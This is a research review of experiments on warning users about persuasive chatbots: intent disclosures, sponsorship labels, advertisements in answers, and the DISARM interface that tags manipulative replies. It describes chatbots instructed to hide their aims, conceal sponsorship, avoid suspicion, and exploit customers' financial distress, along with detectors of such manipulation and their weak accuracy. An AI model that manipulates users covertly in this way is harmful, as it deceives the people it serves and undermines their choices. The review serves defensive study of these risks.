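Rauchfleisch and Jungherr credit their result to specific information about what the chatbot was trying to do. Orchinik and Rand's second experiment casts some doubt on this. One group read the general warning plus a statement that this AI had instructions to make them agree (or disagree) with the question they were about to discuss. This combined warning reduced attitude change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone, and the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.86).

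This does not show that the two warnings work equally well. Each group contained only about 400 people, and the *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 points in either direction. The specific warning could be twice as effective as the general one or no more effective.

The two studies are also compatible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared a notice that never mentioned persuasion with one that explained it in full, and did not test a general warning. Orchinik and Rand's general warning does mention persuasion, and a reader who then meets a one-sided chatbot can infer what the warning left out. Similarly, in the laptop example in the first section, when the user went from slight suspicion to thinking there was an even chance of bias, her confidence fell by more than half as much as it would have if she had been certain.

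However, a general notice can also have no detectable effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to change their minds in three rounds. Among participants who saw no notice, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale. Another group first read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The fall in this group differed by only 0.03 points (95% confidence interval about −0.15 to 0.20).

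The chatbot changed people's views less when the notice said which way it leaned politically. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and their agreement fell by 0.93 points, a drop 23% smaller than without a notice. A fourth group also read about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, a drop 28% smaller than without a notice (interval 16% to 40%).

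The wording may explain why one general notice worked and the other did not. Orchinik and Rand mentioned motives and warned that someone can prompt a model to manipulate. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice described bias as a flaw that the makers are trying to fix, which is close to an ordinary disclaimer. But their warning about training data also described the bias as inadvertent, and it still reduced persuasion. Perhaps readers need to be told either a motive or the direction of the bias before they know what to be suspicious of. This is a guess, since the experiments also differed in other ways, including that one concerned political attitudes and the other mostly beliefs about how the economy works.

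A better experiment would test no warning, a general warning and a specific disclosure, each with a chatbot that tries to persuade and with one that presents both sides. In the existing studies every chatbot tried to persuade, so the general warning was always warranted. With an even-handed chatbot, it might make people discount balanced information. People given an honest specific disclosure would learn that the chatbot had no side to promote, and might trust it more.

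The experiment should also test each disclosure on Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card separately, because their design cannot distinguish the effects of the disclosures. The statement that the chatbot was told to hide its aim especially needs its own test, because it gives users evidence that the campaign is dishonest as well as partisan. If that statement accounts for most of the effect, the same kind of card would have much less effect on a campaign that was open about its purpose. If attitudes vary as much as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, the experiment would need about 1,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 points.

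### Biased models and writing assistants

People who notice that a chatbot is biased may still be influenced by it. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 299 Democrats and Republicans used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without knowing which. In one task they played a city mayor dividing money between four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative version moved 5.5% of the budget to veterans' services and took 5.7% from education.

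Of the people who had used a biased version, 54% recognised the bias when asked at the end, but the model had influenced them about as much as it had influenced everyone else. This is weak evidence against warnings. Only about 50 people in each party recognised the bias, too few to detect a moderate difference. The people the model pushed hardest may also have been the most likely to notice, which would hide any protection that awareness gave. Some may have noticed the bias only when they saw the question, after they had made their decisions.

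Warnings fail most clearly with writing assistants, which suggest how to continue a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and it affected the opinions they expressed both in the post and in a survey afterwards.

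A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman at Cornell Tech tested whether warnings could stop biased AI autocomplete suggestions from shifting people's views, and published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Naaman told Scientific American that the researchers had warned people about the bias both before and after they wrote, and that "nothing helped". The suggestions shaped opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers' explanation, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, is that users in effect write the biased view themselves, and that writing a view can change what a person thinks.

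If warnings work by making people argue back, their failure here makes sense. A user who accepts half a sentence from an assistant is busy writing and has no opponent to argue with. Distraction also seemed to cancel the effect of warnings in the older experiments that Wood and Quinn reviewed. Most participants did not think the suggestions were biased, so some who read the warning may have decided it did not apply to them. The wording may have mattered too. As Naaman describes them, the warnings were about bias and not anyone's aim, much like the general notice that failed in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study.

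### The cost to accurate persuasion

A disclosure that makes people resist a chatbot may also make them resist accurate information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an automated fact-check on the 12,681 factual claims their chatbot made, and it rated 95.7% of them accurate. Their disclosure therefore mostly reduced the influence of accurate information. This isn't obviously bad when the policy is contested, because a set of accurate facts can still be one-sided.

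The loss is easier to see in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where the chatbot defended the consensus among economists. Of the participants who saw no notice, 34.4% abandoned their mistaken belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. The warned participants wrote more than the others and argued harder, in this case to defend a mistake. The extra counterarguing in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study therefore does not by itself show that people evaluated the policies better.

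People who saw the strongest warning also became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 standard deviations) and trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general (by 0.10). Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust, with an interval from a drop of 2.4 points out of 100 to a rise of 0.7. The difference may come from the content of the warnings, since the first was about what people can make any model do and Orchinik and Rand's was about who built the particular model.

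DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings were also selective. The researchers told Republicans that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats that the same model leaned right, using only factual statements and genuine photographs. A party or a rival campaign could do the same to discredit a chatbot whose answers it disliked. Warnings about bias can themselves be a form of persuasion, and nothing in these results suggests that people discount them for that reason.

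Teaching people about AI has a similar drawback. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some participants played the part of a language model in training for about 15 minutes, while others watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money for no particular cause or recommended hotels. The odds of being persuaded (the chance of it happening divided by the chance of it not happening) were 42% lower after the training. In the control group, 32.4% of the people asked for money without a cause agreed to pay, and odds 42% lower would bring that to about 22%, a drop of about 10 percentage points. The estimate has a wide uncertainty interval, and participants knew that they would not really pay.

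The share of people persuaded fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their training made people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether manipulative or legitimate. They see some hope in the amounts people offered. Among those who agreed to pay, trained participants offered more to the charity than untrained ones ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But these groups are small, and because they include only people who agreed to pay, the comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups.

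Conspiracy theories may be an exception. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Thomas Costello and his colleagues, an AI talked people out of such theories. Nautilus describes a follow-up in which the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and asked them to try to convince it in return. The AI was just as persuasive. This is probably the experiment in *Just the facts*, which tested eight versions of a debunking dialogue with GPT-4 on 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted under most of the changes.

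Two differences may explain why announcing the chatbot's aim halved persuasion in Britain but did not matter in the other study. The facts may have been more decisive in the other study, since a specific claim about a past event is easier to settle than the merits of a tax. That study also presented the exchange as an open contest, whereas the British participants learned that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its aim. If people are resisting the concealment, campaigns and health services that state their purpose openly may lose less persuasive power than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's figures suggest. No experiment has yet varied both whether the chatbot is right and whether it discloses its aim, which is necessary to measure properly how much disclosure reduces persuasion.

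*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools against manipulative chatbots, reviews misinformation research on inoculation, which means showing people weakened examples of a manipulative technique before they encounter it. An analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people found that inoculation helped them tell good information from bad without making them distrust everything. In five other studies, inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people spot the technique but not judge what was true, unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. An intent disclosure might likewise do less harm to accurate persuasion if it came with a suggestion to check the chatbot's main claims.

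### Repeated warnings and everyday use

None of these experiments put the same person through several warned conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr concede that their disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it. People might stop reading it, and few companies would choose to impose the ten-second wait that came with the card. Timing also matters. *AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people tended to disregard warnings that interrupted another task, but did so much less when the same warnings came at a quieter moment. A card shown before the chat is therefore better timed than a pop-up during it.

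People could also learn to ignore warnings even if they read every one. If the general warning appeared on every chatbot, it wouldn't help users tell a campaign's chatbot from a neutral one, and those who mostly met harmless chatbots would reasonably stop worrying. Users should be less likely to ignore a specific disclosure, because it would appear only on chatbots with something to disclose. This may be the best argument for specific disclosures, even if the two kinds have the same effect in a single conversation.

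Participants in these studies were also paid for their attention. Of the 1,025 people who reached one of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's cards, only five quit while it was on the screen. Outside a survey, some people would close the chat when they learned that a campaign wanted to change their minds, just as some truck drivers hung up when they learned that a machine was calling. The disclosure would protect those people more than the experiment suggests, but they would also miss whatever the chatbot got right. Others would click past the card without reading it.

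A smaller change in attitude may not mean a smaller change in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI made British adults 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05, although with so few versions the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

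Of the eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot also used this strategy. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but got its extra signatures mainly from people who already did. Supporters may have little reason to argue with a chatbot that says it is trying to get their signature, so disclosing its intent could halve the change in opinion while barely reducing the number of signatures. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment did ask participants to choose which of two housing organisations should receive $100, but the main result averages that choice with answers to four opinion questions, so it does not show whether the warning affected where the money went.

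## Telling people that a chatbot has something to sell

Warning shoppers that a chatbot will promote certain products, and labelling those products, has protected them less than the political warnings did. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, 61.2% of readers picked a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted it without saying so. When readers were warned and the sponsored books were labelled, 55.5% still picked one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

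Readers chose from 5,495 well-rated Kindle titles and expected to receive the book they picked. In the chat versions, each search brought up five matching books, and the software randomly chose one to be sponsored. So sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, and a reader unaffected by the promotion would have picked one about 20% of the time. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, and the results did not differ significantly between them.

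The researchers compared five versions of the shop. The search page put two unmarked sponsored titles at the top of each page of ten results. A neutral chatbot showed the sponsored book first but kept its catalogue description. A persuading chatbot had instructions to make the sponsored book sound much more attractive than the rest and never to reveal the sponsorship. The labelled version kept the instruction to persuade but added the warning and the labels, and the chatbot had to disclose the sponsorship whenever it mentioned a promoted book. In the covert version, the chatbot again had to hide the sponsorship and also avoid raising suspicion.

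| Version of the shop | Picked a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | −5.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | −5.0 points |
| Covert persuading chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | −5.2 points |

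Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference to what people picked. The large increase came from instructing the chatbot to persuade.

### The size of the label effect

20% of readers would have picked a sponsored book by chance. The persuading chatbot raised that share by 41.2 percentage points, and the labelled one by 35.5. The warning and labels therefore removed 5.7 points, or about a seventh of the chatbot's influence. If the baseline is instead the 26.8% who picked a sponsored book with the neutral chatbot, the reduction is about a sixth.

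The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points, which would mean the disclosure removed 31% of the chatbot's influence, to a rise of 1.1 points, which would mean a slight increase in that influence. Halving the influence would have required a fall of 20.6 points, well outside the interval, but a moderate benefit is within it.

Salvi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of about 10 percentage points. They would have needed nearly 1,200 people in each version, about three times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5.7 points. An effect of that size would still matter to a regulator, because it would change the choice of about one shopper in 18.

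The comparison is also weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two chatbots. They tested the unlabelled one in January 2026 and the labelled one in February. OpenAI was starting to test advertisements in ChatGPT in the same weeks. If that news made the February readers warier, the labels themselves had even less effect than the researchers measured.

### How the chatbot promoted its books

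The persuading chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and nearly always praised it more lavishly. But how it described the other books predicted readers' choices better. Readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to pick the sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the others, and about 19 points more likely when it described the others flatly. The next strongest predictor was linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes, at 12 points. These associations may not be causal, because the chatbot adapted its techniques to each conversation.

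If the chatbot's caveats about the other four books help persuade a reader to choose the sponsored one, labeling only the sponsored book leaves much of the persuasion unmarked. She may see the label and discount the praise for that book, but still believe the criticism of the others.

The ordinary persuading chatbot and the covert one both hid the sponsorship, so hiding it does not explain why the covert one was less persuasive. Because the covert chatbot also had to avoid suspicion, it toned down its pitch and described the other books more fully. Differences in technique and wording statistically account for more than 90% of the gap between the two.

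This restraint lowered sponsored choices by 20.5 points, more than three times as much as the warning and labels did. Requiring a shop's chatbot to describe competing products at similar length and with similar care might therefore protect buyers more than a label. It would still leave considerable influence, however, because twice as many readers still picked a sponsored book with the covert chatbot as would have by chance, and few of them noticed.

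### What readers noticed and whether they changed their minds

Even in the labelled version, 60% of readers said they had noticed no bias in the chatbot's recommendations. Those who did notice bias usually identified the right books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the labels but did not connect them to what the chatbot was telling them. Some readers may also not have regarded openly labelled promotion as bias. The exit survey did not ask whether readers had seen the labels or remembered the warning, so inattention could also explain the result.

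After readers had decided whether to keep their book or take a dollar, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, explained that the experiment was about persuasion, and let everyone choose again. Of the roughly 152 people who had used the unlabelled persuading chatbot and kept their book, 26 (17%) switched to the dollar, compared with 23 of 155 (15%) with the labelled chatbot.

Readers who had seen the labels reacted to the debriefing about as strongly as the others, though they should have had less to learn from it. Perhaps the debriefing made clear how the chatbot had been treating the books, which the labels had not. Hearing that they had taken part in a study of manipulation may also have made some people want to show their independence. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

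### Human advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Doctors, brokers and salespeople have long had to disclose financial interests in the advice they give, but experiments on human advisers have found that disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) paid people to estimate the value of a jar of coins, with higher pay for more accurate estimates. The estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers disclosed this conflict of interest to only some of the estimators.

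Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested higher values, and they exaggerated more when they knew that the estimator would be told about the conflict. Estimators who were told discounted the advice, but too little to make up for the extra exaggeration. For example, if disclosure leads an adviser to raise his suggestion by $4 and the estimator to subtract an extra $2, her estimate is still $2 higher than it would have been without disclosure.

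The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more to compensate for people discounting their advice, or because they feel that a warning gives them moral licence to do so.

In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), people chose between two lotteries after hearing from an adviser who would profit if they took the worse one. When the adviser disclosed this, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Rejecting the advice could look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty, or like refusing to help him when he had just explained what he stood to gain. People felt less pressure when a third party made the disclosure, when they chose in private, or when they could change their minds later.

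The tendency to discount biased advice too little is the effect most likely to carry over to chatbots, because it depends on the listener. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" cannot tell how much a neutral adviser would have praised the product, so she has to guess how much to discount the praise.

A company that lost sales because of a label could rewrite its chatbot's instructions to make it exaggerate more until sales recovered. Salvi and colleagues' labelled chatbot showed little sign of extra exaggeration, since it used almost the same techniques as the unlabelled one. But the instructions for both versions already demanded strong persuasion, which left little room for more. The labelled chatbot did sometimes use the disclosure as part of its pitch, by presenting sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality.

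Pressure to comply should be weaker with a chatbot, because a shopper has less reason to worry about offending it and usually chooses alone. In the bookshop, the labels also came from the website, much like a third-party disclosure. The confidence interval includes a rise of at most about one point in sponsored choices, so a large backfire is unlikely there. The risk could be greater with a companion chatbot whose user cares about its approval.

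Disclosure can also discourage people from taking on conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts tended to avoid them when they had the choice. A company that would have to disclose paid recommendations may likewise decide not to sell them. Experiments in which researchers impose the sponsorship, such as the bookshop experiment, cannot measure this benefit.

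### Advertisements inside chatbot answers

People also see advertisements when they ask a chatbot for something other than a product. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for several tasks, including planning a trip. Depending on their group, the answers contained no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. The system chose products to suit the topic and a user profile built from the chat, and the chatbot worked them into its sentences. The label was a "Sponsored" button in the corner of the screen that opened an explanation.

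About half of the 58 people in the labelled groups did not notice the button, and only a few clicked it. Most people who saw advertisements noticed the brand names, but many did not recognise them as advertising. One participant thought the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn "simply because they are popular and trustable sources". Others thought the advertisers' links were references. Among people whose chatbot ran on GPT-4o, those who saw unlabelled advertisements rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than those who saw none did.

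Labels lowered these ratings and made people trust the chatbot less, but the labelled GPT-4o chatbot still scored higher on credibility and helpfulness than the one without advertisements. Each group had only about 30 people, and the chatbot advertised at every opportunity, which a commercial service might not do. Tang and colleagues measured opinions, not purchases.

No button can solve the problem one participant encountered. The participant asked for help with a cover letter, and the chatbot inserted a passage about creating classroom materials with Canva, a design program. If the participant had sent the letter, the employer would have received the advertisement unlabeled, as a statement about the applicant.

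*Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) distinguishes static advertisements, which are separate from the rest of the content, from generative ones, in which sponsored material helps shape the answer. In a generative advertisement, the sponsor may influence the order of the options, the criteria used, or whether a rival is left out. To label this influence properly, a company would have to track which parts of the answer came from sponsored material, as Wu and Bao recommend.

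Readers also seem to prefer an advertisement to be separate from the answer once they know it is an advertisement. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared versions of the same answer with the same advertisement in different places. The researchers converted the comparisons into scores for four positions, where 0.25 for each would mean no preference. Without a label, the advertisement scored 0.35 late in the answer and 0.28 after it. With a label, it scored 0.25 late in the answer and 0.36 after it. The position after the answer also scored highest when people said which advertisement they would be more likely to click, so a separate, labelled advertisement need not be worse for the advertiser. However, the researchers recorded only stated preferences, not clicks.

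Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, propose a system in which the chatbot first writes its answer without sponsored material, and the system then inserts prewritten advertisements between sections. A label can then cover everything the advertiser has paid for, provided the company doesn't change the answer to suit the advertiser. People might still object to such a system. In the researchers' April 2025 survey of 48 people, 65% called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable.

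### Requests that defeat sponsored recommendations

Users can also try to remove the sponsor's influence themselves. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants told the chatbot to stop advertising, and the GPT-4o version complied better than the GPT-3.5 version. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach systematically. It built on *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), in which most of the 23 models, when instructed to favour certain airlines, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as a comparable one.

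The researchers gave similar instructions to ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. A simulated customer asked for a flight to Mumbai, and the options were a sponsored flight at $1,200–1,500 and another at $500–700. The researchers then added one of four short requests to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| Customer's added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
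|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The comparison table matters less than the paper's title implies. The most effective request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which was always the unsponsored one, and asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well. Such a request helps when the user can choose on price alone. It would do little for someone choosing a novel, because the chatbot could favour its sponsor when judging which books are a good match.

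Asking a chatbot to ignore sponsorship is more useful to someone who doesn't know what the right answer looks like. But she has to suspect that there are sponsors, and she could learn that from a disclosure. A notice that stated the chatbot's aim and suggested asking for a neutral comparison might work better than one that only encouraged doubt. The experiment tested models, not shoppers, so we don't know whether people would make this request. A company could also instruct its chatbot to resist such requests.

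The people most at risk may be the least likely to ask. In another test, the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, and a simulated user said they were in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier, Sopa and colleagues did not test their requests in this case, but doubt that someone in urgent need of money would stop to compare options.

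### Why political warnings worked better

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, disclosing a campaign chatbot's intent removed about half of its influence, compared with about a seventh in the bookshop. The difference could come from what the researchers measured. An opinion can move by any amount, but a reader either picks a book or does not, so a weakened pitch may still be enough to make the reader pick it.

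A standard model of choice allows a rough check. In this model, each ordinary book has an appeal of zero and the sponsored book has an appeal of *b*. With five books to choose from, the probability of picking the sponsored one is e^b / (e^b + 4), which is 20% when *b* is zero. The unlabelled chatbot's 61.2% corresponds to a *b* of 1.84. If the disclosure had halved this to 0.92, about 39% of readers would have picked a sponsored book. The observed 55.5% corresponds to 1.61, a fall of only 13%. Even the most favourable end of the confidence interval implies a fall of only 28%. The model assumes that all readers are equally persuadable, which is surely false, but the choice of outcome measure alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

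Weak preferences are a more promising explanation. Around two thirds of the readers preferred a dollar to their chosen book, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. When Salvi and colleagues offered two dollars in a pilot, almost everyone took the money. People who care little about the outcome have little reason to examine a sales pitch. In the older experiments that Wood and Quinn reviewed, warnings did not make people more resistant to persuasion when the topic did not matter to them.

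Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that their disclosure's effect depended on how much people initially supported the policy. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because someone in the middle of the scale may be indifferent or may care a lot and feel torn. A better test would repeat the bookshop experiment with something expensive, such as a laptop or a pension.

It may also matter that the labels described the books, while the political card described the chatbot. The bookshop's warning did disclose part of the chatbot's aim, that it would promote some products, but the political card quoted the chatbot's instructions.

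However, telling people about a chatbot's bias does not always weaken its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real dilemma from their own relationships with a chatbot, which tended to flatter them. Labels that disclosed this tendency reduced trust in the chatbot's morals by about 0.2 standard deviations and made people slightly less willing to use it again, but did not reduce its influence. A flattering chatbot mostly supports what users already want to believe, so even those who are warned may have little wish to argue. Users could be similarly reluctant to argue with a sponsored chatbot that recommends an appealing book.

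Finally, a voter who distrusts a campaign chatbot can keep the opinion she started with, but the readers had no earlier choice to return to and had to pick a book. The persuading chatbot had described the sponsored book in detail and often gave the others only a flat line or two, and the researchers had asked readers not to look for information elsewhere. Disclosure gave readers a reason to doubt the chatbot's praise, but those who doubted it still knew little about the alternatives.

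Researchers could tell these explanations apart by adding two features to the labelled bookshop, each alone and both together: a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, and the catalogue's own description of every book. If readers mainly didn't understand the motive behind the recommendations, the card should reduce sponsored choices more. If they mainly lacked information about the other books, the descriptions should reduce them more, even among readers who never think about that motive.

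## Exposing hidden aims and tactics during a conversation

The researchers in the political and shopping experiments could write accurate notices because they had also written the chatbots' instructions. A company or campaign that wants to steer users secretly will not supply an honest notice, so someone else has to work out what the chatbot is doing and tell users during the conversation.

A chatbot's hidden aim can influence users' beliefs when they ask for ordinary advice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 British and American adults consult a chatbot about a practical question of their choice, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the chatbot secretly aimed to serve its owner, for example by making users depend on it, share more data or spend more money. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement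 with a related belief, such as that companies generally act in their users' best interests. A harmful aim doubled the odds that they moved towards the harmful belief.

### An interface that labels manipulation

Smith and colleagues adapted the harmful version of this chatbot to test DISARM, their interface for exposing manipulative replies, on 488 American adults. Participants rated eight beliefs, then chose a topic from those they had rated low. The chatbot tried to strengthen that belief without revealing that it had an agenda. For example, if someone asked about managing money, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. Before each reply, it wrote a private plan naming at most one tactic and one hidden aim. It had to vary both and back off when the user resisted.

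The 250 people in the control group used an ordinary chat window. For the other 238, DISARM interrupted the conversation after the chatbot's third reply. A notice in the middle of the screen warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in its latest reply. DISARM also put tags under earlier replies that contained a manipulative tactic, so people could see that the manipulation had already begun.

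After a short tutorial, DISARM tagged manipulative replies as they arrived, and people could choose whether to view the highlighted phrase and its explanation. A summary styled like a nutrition label showed the share of replies that used a tactic, the hidden aims, and what a healthier assistant would have done. Everyone had to send at least seven messages.

| Outcome | Scale | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
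|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the chatbot's aim | 0–100 | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Rise in confidence in the belief rating | 0–100 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions | 1–7 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Perceived bias of the advice | 1–7 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Intention to act on at least some of the advice | 1–7 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

The DISARM interface reduced the belief shift by 78%. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). This reduction was larger than with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card, but DISARM also disclosed more. It combined a general warning, tactic disclosures and an intent disclosure, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which parts protected people.

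The 78% figure could be too high or too low. People who have just learned that a chatbot is manipulating them may under-report how much their views moved to avoid looking gullible, which would exaggerate the protection. But participants chose from topics they had rated low, so some of the movement in both groups was probably the same drift towards milder answers that complicates Orchinik and Rand's results. If 3 points of the movement in each group were drift, DISARM removed nearly all of the real persuasion.

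Trust in the chatbot's intentions fell by 0.84 standard deviations, but users' intention to follow its advice fell by only 0.52. This gap isn't necessarily a failure, because people can distrust an adviser and still find some of the advice sensible. But a fall in trust overstates how much less people will rely on the advice.

Revealing the hidden aim to everyone at the end had a smaller effect. The control group's intention to follow the advice fell from 4.2 to 3.6, which was still higher than the 3.2 that people with DISARM had reported before the reveal. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for a month to a companion chatbot that had undisclosed goals for each conversation. When they later learned about those goals, some felt empowered and others felt disenchanted.

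DISARM also affected opinions of other chatbots. Agreement that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale among people who had used DISARM and by 0.06 in the control group, although by then both groups knew about the manipulation. The experiment included no honest chatbot, so it is unclear whether DISARM made users' trust better calibrated.

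### How people responded to the labels

Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages written by the people who had DISARM. People carried on without resistance in 40.5% of the messages, argued with the content of the advice in 28.4%, and tried to redirect the chatbot in 24.0%, for example by asking for other options. They confronted its motives in only 4.6%, with questions such as "are you trying to manipulate me".

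These figures include messages from before the notice. Roughly three of the eight or so messages each person sent came before it, so the share of later messages that confronted the chatbot's motives could be as high as 7%. The researchers did not classify the control group's messages, so we don't know whether the labels changed what people wrote. But people's beliefs shifted much less with the labels, even though few messages confronted the chatbot, which suggests that the labels mainly changed how people read the replies.

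People who more often offered no resistance also moved further towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28). People who were hard to persuade may have argued more, so this does not show that arguing protects people.

Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", which warns people about manipulation but implies that they can safely keep talking. Their experiment could not test this because participants could not leave before the seventh message. But participants became about as confident in their answers with the labels as without them, which gives some grounds for concern. The researchers suggest responses that range with severity from helping users question the chatbot to giving them a clear way to switch to another assistant or a human source. They also suggest that a chatbot should drop its hidden aim when a user objects, but this would require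 cooperation from whoever gave it that aim.

### Detecting manipulation from the text

DISARM's labels came from the chatbot's private plans. Smith and colleagues chose this design to test the effect of accurate labels without a detector's errors. In practice, someone trying to expose a manipulative chatbot will not have its plans and must rely on the text of the conversation.

Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model's labels for the same replies hardly agreed with theirs, with a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11.

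Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the labels agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), for example, two people judged whether chatbots had completed their users' tasks. They agreed on 62% of the labels, but kappa was only 0.25, which implies that they would have agreed on about 49% by chance. Their agreement therefore exceeded chance by only 13 percentage points out of a possible 51.

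The human disagreement is itself a problem, because developers need reliable labels to train and test a detector. Labeling is difficult partly because manipulative tactics resemble ordinary advice. The 17 tactics that Smith and colleagues took from Shen and colleagues include invoking experts and describing what someone stands to lose, and an honest financial adviser might do both. Shen and colleagues' annotators chose the same tactic for only 55% of replies.

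Other automatic judges have also performed poorly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared an AI judge with university experts on eight manipulative cues. The judge was right 57% of the time, and 30% of the cues it flagged were false alarms.

Detectors do better with a narrower question and training examples. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied customer service chatbots that exploit something a customer has revealed. In one scenario, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the chatbot recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When instructed to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

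The researchers gave 15 models goals like this across 540 scenarios. Fourteen of the models promoted the goal, and 12 exploited distress or financial strain to do so. They then trained small language models to recognise which sales pitches exploited the customer's situation. These detectors were right 79% of the time given only the reply and 83% given the customer's message as well, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose models without this training averaged 62% at best.

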